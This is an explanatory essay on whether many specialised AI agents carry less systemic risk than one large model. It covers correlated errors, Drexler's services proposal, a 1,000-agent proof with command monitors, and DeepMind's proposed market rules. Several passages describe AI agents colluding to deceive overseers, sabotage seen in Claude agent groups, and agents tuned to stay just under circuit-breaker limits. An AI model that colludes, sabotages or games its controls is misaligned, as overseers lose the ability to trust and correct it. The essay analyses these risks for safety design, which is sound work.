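# Do many specialised AI agents carry less systemic risk than one large model?

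## What is being compared, and when spreading risk works

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools and instructions, that takes actions towards a goal. Several agents that exchange messages, goods or work make up a multi-agent system, whether they run on one underlying model or several. Some researchers think such systems are a safer way to build powerful AI than a single large model. They picture many specialised agents that deal with one another through prices, contracts and competition. If one agent fails, they expect the rest to carry on, so the damage stays small. Other researchers doubt that the damage would stay small, because the agents often share training data, underlying models and sources of information. Such agents can fail together, collude, or pass an error along until it affects the whole system.

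The dispute is about systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working rather than that one member of it fails. The term is common in finance. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole, lists five sources of systemic risk. Two of them, leverage and the funding of slow-to-sell assets with money that can be withdrawn quickly, belong to banking. The other three apply quite directly to AI agents. Many institutions may have the same exposure, so that one small event hits them all. They may depend on one another, in a chain or around a hub, so that one default causes others. Or a critical service may have very few suppliers, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows machines.

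The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A single model can carry that kind of risk by itself, so the term may not mean the same thing in a law as it does in a paper.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same. "Monoculture" also covers populations of different models that behave alike.

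A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail at once. Engineers also call this a "common-cause failure", a phrase that *On the definition of common-cause failures* says "means different things to different people". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first worried about identical components in near-identical conditions. Its *Item C-13* records how the concern grew to include sensors that serve both the control and the protection system, domino effects, and single faults with several simultaneous results. The NRC warned its licensees that such failures can be a major cause of breakdown in highly redundant systems, and gave the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example. A monoculture is prone to common-mode failures, but quite different agents can suffer one too, for instance if they all read the same false news report.

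### Four arrangements

A bank might handle loan applications in five steps: read the documents, confirm the applicant's identity, estimate income, score the risk, and write the decision.

The bank could have one model do all five steps for everybody. If the model goes down, lending stops.

The bank could run a hundred copies of that model, each with its own pile of applications. It would then lose only one per cent of its capacity if a server crashed. But if the model misreads a certain kind of payslip, all hundred copies misread it, so running more copies doesn't reduce the risk from that sort of fault.

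It could buy three different models, have each score the same application, and go with the majority, so that two models can outvote a third's mistake. A set of models that answer the same question, with a rule for combining their answers, is called an ensemble.

Or it could give each step to a different agent, such as a document reader or an identity checker. This is specialisation, which is what people usually picture in an economy of AI agents. No agent in the line can do another's job.

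Real systems mix these. The bank's five specialists may well be one model given five sets of instructions, in which case the bank still depends on a single model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that in current agent software, role names do not make a system dependable, and replicas of one model tend to make the same errors.

### How far averaging helps

The case for spreading risk rests on the arithmetic of averages. Suppose a bank takes the mean of N agents' estimates of the same quantity, such as the chance that an applicant will default. Each agent's error is zero on average and has variance σ² (the average squared size of the error). The correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

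The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² each, and N(N−1) ordered pairs that contribute ρσ² each. Taking the mean divides the total by N²:

Variance of the mean = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term is the error specific to each agent. Some agents guess too high and others too low, so these errors cancel and the term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second term is the error the agents share. It does not depend on N, so averaging over more agents does not reduce it.

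With N = 100 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.01 when ρ = 0, a hundredth of what one agent would give. A modest correlation of ρ = 0.3 raises it to 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307, which is about 31 times as high, though still less than a third of the variance of one agent.

The same result is easier to feel as a head count. Divide the variance of one agent by the variance of the mean, and you get the number of fully independent agents that would do equally well:

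Effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For a hundred agents at ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten agents give 2.7, so the next ninety add roughly half an effective agent in total. As N grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 at a correlation of 0.1, 3.33 at 0.3 and 2 at 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the same effect in language models, putting a panel of nine at about 2.2 independent votes.

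The correlation has more than one source, which limits how much buying from several suppliers can help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part common to one family of models, a part common to every agent, and a part specific to each agent. If the family part accounts for 0.2 of the variance and the part common to every agent for 0.1, a hundred agents from one family have ρ = 0.3 and the variance of 0.307 from before. Spreading the hundred evenly over four unrelated families cuts the family part to a quarter, 0.05, but leaves the 0.1 unchanged. The total variance is then 0.157, which makes the hundred agents worth a little over six independent ones, about twice as many as with one family but still far fewer than a hundred. When Ross and colleagues gave the same 64 trading scenarios to seven language models, the floor was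 roughly half of a single model's variance.

The formula assumes that all agents are equally noisy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that with unequal variances, the effective number is no longer a plain ratio of variances. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every agent overestimates every applicant's income by a tenth, the variance can be tiny and the bank is still wrong about everyone. And ρ can change with circumstances, so a correlation measured in quiet times may be far too low for a day when all the agents receive the same false report.

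### Specialisation is not redundancy

Averaging needs several agents working on the same question, but specialists each work on a different one. When a decision is right only if every specialist's step is right, each added step makes a wrong decision more likely. If each of the bank's five specialists is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a right loan decision is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This rule is as old as reliability engineering; the US Department of Defense's reliability handbook traces what was probably the first reliability model to the team behind the German V-1 missile.

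If three independent agents, each wrong 5% of the time, vote on a single step, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. This is the chance that exactly two of them err (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.0071) plus the chance that all three do (0.05³ = 0.0001). *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, has names for both arrangements. The line of specialists is a "series" system, and the vote is an "r out of n" system, which works as long as at least r of its n members do.

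One large model that performs the same five steps at 95% accuracy each also succeeds 77% of the time, so that figure is not due to specialisation. Specialisation can, however, change the accuracy of each step. If a narrower job lifts each agent to 99%, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. There are reasons to expect some such gain. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a single agent that grows less accurate as its working text fills up, and compares it with a chain of fresh agents that each lose a little information at the handoff. On a long enough task, the chain can do better. It does so because each agent errs less often, but when one does err, there is still no other agent to back it up.

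To get both, the bank would need three voting agents on each of the five steps, or fifteen in all. The chain would then be right about 96% of the time, provided that the agents' errors are independent and the votes are always counted correctly.

Neither proviso can be taken for granted. Anchan and Sen work through a simple case in which, with probability ρ, a single random draw makes all the voters right or all of them wrong, and otherwise they err independently. At ρ = 0.3, the three-agent vote is wrong 2.0% of the time instead of 0.7%. Adding voters cannot bring this below ρ times the individual error rate, here 1.5%. Anchan and Sen also warn that pairwise correlations alone do not determine this floor, so measuring them is not enough to know how often the whole panel will be wrong together. For agents that fail 5.5% of the time with a pairwise correlation of 0.12, the floor is 0.7% if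 the dependence has this simple form, but it can be anything up to 3.1% under other forms with the same failure rate and correlation.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats the voting rule as another component that can fail. In the bank's case, a voting step that fails 5% of the time would raise the three-agent panel's error to 5.7%, worse than one agent alone. The paper also tests a panel in a system that reads official hazard statements for chemicals from web pages. On substances with two or more statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70, so it protected well against choosing a weaker model but did not improve on the best one. The test covered only nine substances, submitted ten times each, which is too few to separate the vote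 from the best model with any confidence. The paper also notes that, regardless of these results, all three models will read the wrong page if an earlier agent fetches it.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applies ecologists' distinction between functional and response diversity to AI. Functional diversity means that the members of a system do different things. Response diversity means that members which do the same thing react differently to a disturbance, which lets the system survive it. A market of specialists has plenty of functional diversity by design, but that doesn't mean it has response diversity, which can't be judged from the number of agents.

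### Average loss and everything failing at once

People can also mean different things by "less risk". It can mean a smaller average loss or a smaller chance that everything fails together, and an arrangement can improve one while worsening the other.

Suppose a hundred banks use separately built agents that each fail on 5% of days, independently of one another. On an average day five banks are in trouble, and all hundred will almost certainly never be in trouble on the same day. If they all switch to one better model that fails on 2% of days, the average drops to two banks a day, but all hundred are now in trouble together about seven days a year. Someone looking at a single bank would see only that its failures had become less frequent.

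Correlation between failures does not always increase risk. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) compares two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75% and the chance that both do is 0.25%. With a correlation of about 0.3, the first figure falls to 8.33% and the second rises to 1.67%, nearly seven times as high. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. Correlation therefore slightly lowers the risk for two links in a chain, where one failure ruins the job, but greatly raises it for an agent and its backup, where the job is lost only if both fail.

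Economists have studied both measures. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, look at the average loss across the worst outcomes. In their model, adding more agents built on a common foundation model cannot reduce that loss below a certain level, though the numbers they use are illustrative. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that average performance can also suffer. Two firms that both adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm can end up with worse hires than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgement. How much worse is debatable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one such hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare. That limit applies to the average, so one bad update could still bring a market that satisfies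 it to a standstill.

It is therefore easy to mistake evidence about one arrangement, or one kind of loss, for evidence about another. Readers can guard against this by asking what the researchers compared (one model, copies of it, different models on one task, or specialists), what failed (a single answer, a single agent, or the whole system), and whether the failures were independent and anyone checked that they were.

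## Drexler's proposal to build AI as many separate services

Early writing about the dangers of advanced AI mostly imagined a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any mental task a person can. It would improve itself until it far surpassed its makers, and then pursue its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that nobody needs to build such a machine, because a large collection of limited AI services could do the same work. He calls this collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

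A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. The task has a limited scope, and the system gets limited time and computing power to do it. Drexler's recurring example is machine translation. A translation system takes in a sentence, translates it into another language, and stops. It may draw on a vast knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but it has no goal beyond translating that sentence.

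Larger services use smaller ones. The bank from the loan example might buy document reading from one supplier and identity checks from another, and use a third service to combine the results. Drexler expects this sort of variety, but he considers the model compatible with strong centralisation, so one company could in principle run every service.

To be comprehensive, the collection of services has to cover everything an AGI could do, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. Drexler meets this requirement by treating the development of new services as a service itself. If a hospital wanted a system to plan its operating schedule, development services would discuss the request with the staff, propose designs, build and test one, and monitor it in use.

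### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own progress enormously, but he disagrees that this requires a machine that improves itself. AI research consists of many different jobs, such as designing training methods, building tests and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires competence at everything. Researchers had automated parts of this work by 2017. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too, and better AI will then speed up the research that produces better AI. But this cycle involves a whole research industry, and no program in it has to change itself. A system that designs a better translator produces a separate program, which developers can test before anyone uses it.

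Drexler also thinks developers would have little reason to build a self-improving agent. It would have to be good at AI development before it became good at something like seizing power. At that earlier stage, its developers could use the same skill as an ordinary research tool and still see the steps of the work.

Central development also lets developers pool experience. A carmaker can collect data from its whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles of driving a day, train one better driving system and send it to every car. No single car could learn that quickly. Drexler counts this as an efficiency, but it also creates a monoculture, because every car then has the same faults.

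Drexler does not present CAIS as safe in itself. Somebody could use the services to build a dangerous agent, and he thinks somebody will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also worries that many harmless services could interact in ways that make them behave like one harmful agent, and he leaves that problem to further study.

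### Computing as a market

Drexler had worked on a related idea three decades earlier. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed letting programs trade for processor time and memory, which operating systems allocated by fixed central rules. Every machine resource would have an owner, who would charge programs for using it. The programs would pass those costs on to whatever they served, perhaps adding a royalty, and the end user would pay for everything. Miller and Drexler called such systems "agoric", after the agora, the Greek marketplace. Google DeepMind has more recently made a related proposal for regulated markets of AI agents.

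Each program would need only a simple rule to keep working as long as its product sells for more than the inputs cost. Suppose a document-reading program pays two cents a page for processor time and sells each page for three. If urgent work elsewhere pushes the price of processor time up to four cents, the program should stop, which frees the processor for the urgent work. The program needs no information about that work, and no central scheduler has to rank the two jobs.

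Miller and Drexler took this reasoning from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a certain ship is half empty or a certain machine idle. A planner who works from statistics can't use this knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Prices let people act on it without sharing it. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

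Neither work is about the risk of everything failing at once. Hayek does mention one source of resilience: goods keep flowing partly because another supplier steps in when one fails to deliver. But the second supplier has to be able to do the first one's job, and must not have failed for the same reason. There is also a downside to people needing to know so little. A tin user who sees only the price can't tell a real shortage from a false rumour that traders believe, and will cut back in either case.

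It is unclear how far Hayek's premise applies to AI agents. A thousand copies of one model learned the same things in training, so a central planner running on that model would have the same knowledge. The copies' knowledge is dispersed if each one reads a different customer's files. A market among them might therefore allocate work very well while every copy makes the same error, such as misreading one kind of payslip.

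### Why separate services might be safer

Drexler's simplest safety argument is that a system with a narrow task has little use for power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that agents with very different long-term goals would share some intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help an agent achieve whatever it wants in the future. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals that concern the future. A translation system with one sentence to translate gains nothing from acquiring resources, and making it more intelligent doesn't change that, since any level of intelligence can serve a small goal. Drexler also argues that developers who optimise a service for speed and cost will remove computation that doesn't help with its task, leaving none to spare for planning world domination.

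This argument is good on what a service will try to do, but weaker on how much damage it can do by accident. The faulty CrowdStrike update came from a specialised product with no goals of its own, and it caused widespread damage because so many organisations depended on that product. Similarly, an identity checker with modest goals could stop lending across a whole country if it failed and every bank used it.

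Drexler also argues that developers can oversee a system of services even if the insides of neural networks stay hard to read. They can decide what data each service receives, and a service can't pass on information it never had. They can also watch which services call on which others. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally consult services for preparing and delivering food. If it began to consult one for making neurotoxins, a monitor could raise the alarm without understanding the system's internal workings. A single large model could do both kinds of reasoning inside the same network, so there might be no request to intercept.

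Inspection of this kind works best against strange requests and is much less effective against ordinary-looking mistakes. If the bank's document reader reports an income of 52,000 instead of 25,000, the message still has the right format and goes to the right place. To catch the error, a person or another AI has to compare the figure with the document, and an AI checker must not misread the document in the same way.

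Using AIs to check one another raises a further worry, which is that very capable systems might cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile. His argument is about systems that answer questions, and it starts from the conditions under which collusion is easy: the participants are few and similar, they deal with one another repeatedly, they can see what the others do, and the scheme works even if some of them drop out. Developers can reverse all of this:

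- They can have several systems propose answers and several others criticise them, so that one honest critic is enough to expose a false answer.
- They can build the systems differently and give them opposed objectives.
- They can start each system afresh for every question, with no memory of earlier ones, so that no system can reward or punish another for what it did last time.
- They can give each system only the information its task requires, so that it knows little about the others' circumstances.

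On this view, a system clever enough to consider colluding would also be clever enough to see that the attempt was likely to fail. Drexler adds that developers have reasons beyond preventing collusion to adopt most of these measures, since rival proposals and varied critics produce better answers.

Adding critics helps less when they share errors. Suppose each critic exposes a false answer half the time. If five critics act independently, all five stay silent in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵). If they instead share errors in the way that Anchan and Sen assumed for voters, with one common cause deciding for all of them 30% of the time, all five stay silent in about 17% of cases (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵), and adding more critics cannot bring that below 15%. The result is the same whether the critics are colluding or have all missed the same mistake.

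Drexler says that independent checks require diversity. Many current systems lack it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Those agents all came from one family of models, so the experiments do not refute an argument about diverse systems, but the groups resemble the teams of agents that companies run. Economists have also looked for collusion among pricing and trading algorithms.

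### A balance of power

Another argument for having many AIs applies even if they are not narrow. If a single AI ends up in control of everything, its makers have to get its values right at the first attempt, whereas if many AIs have roughly equal power, a badly made one is a setback that people can learn from before they build the next. Developers used trial and error on earlier models to find methods that make language models behave reasonably well, and few people could have designed those methods in advance.

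The other AIs could also contain a rogue one, much as a society contains its criminals without making everybody honest. Even the strongest AI might be unable to defeat several rivals that joined forces against it. Drexler makes the related argument that a world with strong AI security services could withstand hostile superintelligent agents.

Containment works only if defence is not much weaker than attack. If one AI could release a pathogen that spread faster than anyone could respond, a well-behaved majority would be little help. The majority also has to be well behaved. If ten companies train their models in much the same way and one model turns on its owners, that is a reason to worry about the other nine. The balance-of-power argument therefore depends on the AIs being independent of each other, as the argument about critics does.

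Competition may also erode good values. Suppose two AIs can each grow by 10% a year if they reinvest everything, but one spends a tenth of its gains on people's needs and so grows by only 9%. After a century, the selfish AI is about 2.5 times as large. If full reinvestment doubled an AI's resources every year, the same gap would open in about 18 years. AIs that learn from one another may also change their values more or less at random, and most random changes would lead away from what people want. A world of many AIs could therefore start out well aligned with human wishes and gradually become misaligned without any single AI seizing control. Laws and customers could counteract this, but they would have to do so for as long as the competition lasted.

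### Would one large system do the work better?

Drexler's forecast requires services to compete with unified systems, and his critics doubted that they could. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example was writing the post itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how to divide that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them.

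In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson collects and answers related points from other critics. He quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who noted that in vision and language, systems trained "end to end", from raw input to final output, had done better than systems whose structure people designed. Shah expected services to arrive before AGI, but he also expected a single AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

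Hanson also quotes Peter McCluskey on the task of curing cancer. Drexler would want people to break the task into narrower goals and check that each was acceptable, which might delay the cure by hours or months compared with an agent that worked without these steps. McCluskey could not think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

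Hanson's answer comes from the economics of firm size. Most scholars today do not think that even unregulated firms would grow into the few giant monopolies that Marx and Engels expected of capitalism. Economists study what limits a firm's size as a question of "make or buy". A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. A bank, for example, will set its own lending policy but buy its electricity. Hanson expects AI to divide up in a similar way, and thinks the critics underestimate how much internal structure large software systems need. For those who fear large AI firms, he recommends removing the things that favour size, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

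Miller and Drexler had already drawn on the same economics in 1988. The economist Ronald Coase had asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient, and the answer is that trading has costs, such as negotiating, keeping accounts and establishing trust. For very small programs these costs would exceed the gains from trade, so Miller and Drexler expected programs to group into centrally directed "firms" that trade with each other.

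We know from the make-or-buy theory which costs matter, but not how large they will be for AI. Agents might negotiate contracts very cheaply, which favours small units, but copies of one model might also coordinate far more easily than the departments of a company, which favours large ones. Hanson's reply is also about the size of firms, not how many different models they use. A thousand small firms that all buy the same model still form a monoculture. Outsourcing can make this worse if every firm picks the same cheap supplier for a task that it used to do in its own way.

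Ngo also argued that something has to combine the services when a new task comes along, a difficulty that Hanson's answer does not remove. This orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and assembles their work, would need to understand the world broadly and follow long plans. It could become the sort of powerful, goal-directed system that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo expected commercial pressure to favour such systems. A chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice has no further function, and the company might then give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

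Even an orchestrator with no bad goals is a weak point, since every job passes through it. Still, Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, though he doubted whether it would stay competitive for long.

### How the forecast has fared

Shah and Ngo were right that general-purpose models would win out over specialised ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that has helped with large software migrations, designed working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Fable and Mythos are both this model, with different safeguards against misuse.

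Drexler was more accurate about how companies would deliver such models. Anthropic sells this one by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers pay for pieces of work, and improvements arrive as new numbered versions. The model is therefore sold as a service, but the same general model handles every task.

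Customers can also run these models in teams. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent hands out work to teammates that run in parallel. Anthropic has tried the same pattern on a far larger scale. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One agent led the other 999, and all of them ran on an early version of Fable 5.2. They were given 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results from an earlier version of the proof. They finished in 28.7 hours.

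In Coase's terms, the team was a firm rather than a market, because the lead assigned tasks and the agents used a shared database to claim work and leave notes. The agents were a thousand copies of one model rather than differently trained specialists. When the researchers ran about 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved that problem, but the agents still shared the model, the database, the store of finished work and the gateway that connected them to all three.

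Some of the safeguards closely resemble Drexler's controls at the boundaries. The agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor separately reviewed the team's actions. The most important check on the proof itself was Lean, which works quite differently from a language model. Lean would have rejected a faulty step even if all thousand agents had shared the mathematical misconception behind it. Few jobs have a checker like that, and no program can prove, for example, that a bank has estimated an applicant's income correctly.

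The experiment provides little evidence about whether teams are safer than single agents, because the researchers did not compare the team with a single agent or with a team of different models. It is also unclear how much the team's structure contributed to its speed. The first version of the proof took dozens of agents 11 days, but those agents ran on an older model and could not start from 47 finished results.

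Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This gives Drexler some support, since it favours bounded services over an open market of independent agents. However, the service an agent calls may well be another copy of itself.

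## Google DeepMind's proposal for regulated markets of AI agents

Drexler left open the problem of harmless services that together behave like one harmful agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by five researchers at Google DeepMind, addresses this problem. It argues that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that individually fall short of AGI, and it proposes rules for the markets where such agents would trade.

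They call such a network a patchwork AGI. Their example is producing a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to find a company's filings, another to extract figures such as revenue, and another to write and run code that analyses the trend. It then assembles the results. None of these agents could produce the report alone. If a network could combine its agents' skills in this way across a broad enough range of work, it would have general intelligence that none of its members had.

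This network could form without anyone intending to build it. Agents might gain abilities gradually by hiring one another, or a better orchestrator might connect existing agents and make the whole network suddenly more capable. People might not notice, because there would be no launch date and no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring for tasks that a group of agents can solve but no member can solve alone, and checking records of which agents work together for stable clusters.

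Part of the case for this hypothesis is out of date. The paper describes most models as limited to software tasks that take a person under three hours, but single general models have since completed much longer ones. The more one model can do, the less likely a network is to reach general ability first. The proposed rules don't depend on which comes first, though, because they could also govern dealings between several AGIs.

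### Why there might be many agents

The economic argument is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a general model reads a payslip for 40 cents and a specialist for 4 cents (both figures are invented). A bank could use a router, a program that picks an agent for each task, to send 95% of payslips to the specialist and the hardest 5% to the general model. The average cost would be 5.8 cents per payslip, about a seventh of the general model's price. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper.

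This is a good reason to expect many agents, but not to expect them to be independent. If every bank's router picks the agent that reads payslips best, the same agent reads everybody's payslips. Digital agents can also be copies of one base model. The paper lists this as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

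There may not be many separate firms either. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the limits on a firm's size, such as slow communication and shirking, seem to be human problems. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all its others. They describe an economic model in which falling coordination costs cause a sudden switch from many specialised firms to a few large ones. Hanson expected the economics of firm size to keep AI divided up, so economists can get opposite forecasts from the same theory, depending on how high they think agents' coordination costs will be.

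### The market rules

The proposal has four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. Each market rule in the first layer targets a particular failure.

**Insulation** is meant to stop trouble among agents from spreading to everyone else. Agents would trade in a sandbox separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check actions such as payments before they took effect. Barriers inside the sandbox would, for instance, stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds customer data. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also suggests giving agents their own currency, so that a crash in their market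 would not immediately spread to markets that use ordinary money.

**Identity** rules would give each agent an unforgeable identifier in a central directory, linked to the verified person or company that owns it. This would make it harder for one cheat to pose as many sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a second-hand market in which a single deceptive seller ran several accounts with separate reputations and flooded the market with misleading listings. The language models it tested largely failed to keep that market honest on their own.

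Identifying an AI agent's owner doesn't settle who is liable for harm the agent causes. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars can't foresee much about how it will try.

**Reputation** would determine which agents get access to which work, and agents that breach trust would quickly lose it. This is meant to keep out repeat offenders. But according to research that Hadfield and Koh cite, long public records can make customers herd towards a few agents with good histories. A reputation system might then create the shared dependence that a market of many agents is supposed to avoid.

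An agent would put up a **deposit** before starting a high-stakes task. The deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

**Circuit breakers** would slow or halt trading when a warning sign, such as a jump in the number of transactions, crossed a threshold. The response could range from a higher charge on one very fast agent to a pause on all non-essential activity. Circuit breakers are meant to stop a cascade, in which one agent's faulty output becomes the next agent's input, before people have time to react.

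**Limits on concentration** would prevent any agent, owner or group from gathering so much computing power or influence that it could resist correction. Some evidence suggests that agent markets tend to become concentrated. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people bought services from experts, but with language models as both buyers and experts. A larger share of agents than of people took part, but trade among the agents was much more concentrated. Tomašev and colleagues recommend research on ways to keep agents diverse, but do not say how many different models a market would need.

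### A charge on harmful side effects

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the person causing it has no reason to consider. Economists have long proposed taxing harmful externalities so that the price of an action includes the damage it does. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to a shared database that agents search for information. If one agent fills it with near-duplicates, other agents' searches become slower and less accurate. They propose charging a fee for each new entry, with higher fees for entries that are more similar to existing ones.

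Suppose an agent gains 2 cents from every summary it saves, and a complete duplicate costs the other agents 10 cents by making their searches worse. (These figures are invented; the paper gives no prices.) A summary that is 95% redundant then costs the others 9.5 cents. With no fee, the agent saves it, and the agents together lose 7.5 cents. If the fee is 10 cents multiplied by the redundant share, the agent would have to pay 9.5 cents to gain 2, so it doesn't save the summary. It would still save a summary that is 10% redundant, because the fee would be only 1 cent. If the agent had been saving 10,000 of the 95% redundant summaries a day, the fee would prevent a loss of $750 a day.

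The calculation is easy once someone knows the harm, but a similarity score measures harm poorly. If two agents independently read the same payslip and both record an income of 25,000, the score treats the second entry as redundant, even though it could help expose a misreading. A false income of 52,000 would count as new information. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own way of valuing information. They would also reserve the low fee for entries that can be verified, so someone would have to verify them.

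### Whether penalties change what agents do

Charges and forfeited deposits prevent harm only if somebody responds to them. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulated markets with several of the proposed rules. It gave every deal a probability of being harmful and measured "toxicity" as the average probability across accepted deals. Total welfare was 262 when agents paid nothing for the harm they caused and −67 when they paid in full, but toxicity was 0.315 in both cases.

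This result is less damaging to the case for the tax than it looks, because these agents mostly followed fixed scripts and could not react to a price. They made the same deals and paid more tax. In a companion experiment with full charging, the standard for accepting deals could adapt, and toxicity fell by 34%.

Aiersilan and Savitt also report that a strict package of taxes, audits and freezes cut welfare by 40% and left toxicity at 0.300, the same as in a market with no rules. This would be a poor test of the rules even with better agents, because the strict market also had different payoffs and two extra badly behaved members. The package may have kept a worse population from producing higher toxicity.

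The results on circuit breakers are more informative, because only the threshold changed. The breaker froze any agent whose recent toxicity exceeded the threshold. A threshold of 0.35 gave the lowest toxicity, 0.300. Tightening it to 0.20 cut welfare by almost two thirds but also raised toxicity to 0.335. In a separate scenario, agents programmed to stay just under the limits evaded the controls and pushed toxicity to 0.353. Tomašev and colleagues expect real agents to do this too, and recommend thresholds that change and are hidden from agents. In another scenario, half the agents were hostile, and the safeguards ended up stopping all trade. A temporary halt may be much better than a cascade, but a breaker that permanently stops trading causes a systemic failure itself.

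Language models can at least read about a penalty, but that may not be enough to deter them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports 79 simulations of a small town whose inhabitants, all versions of the model Grok, could steal, assault one another and burn down buildings. In the study that examined punishment most closely, the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Blocking crimes in advance worked far better. Across 18 runs, the software refused all 341 attempted crimes.

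The finding in that study is largely about one agent, which committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions had prompted it to offend. All three researchers also helped to design the system of rules that did the blocking. Still, the result favours gateways and access controls over fines. Unlike punishment in the simulated town, deposits can compensate the victim, and they cost the owner money, which gives the owner a reason to fix the agent or switch it off.

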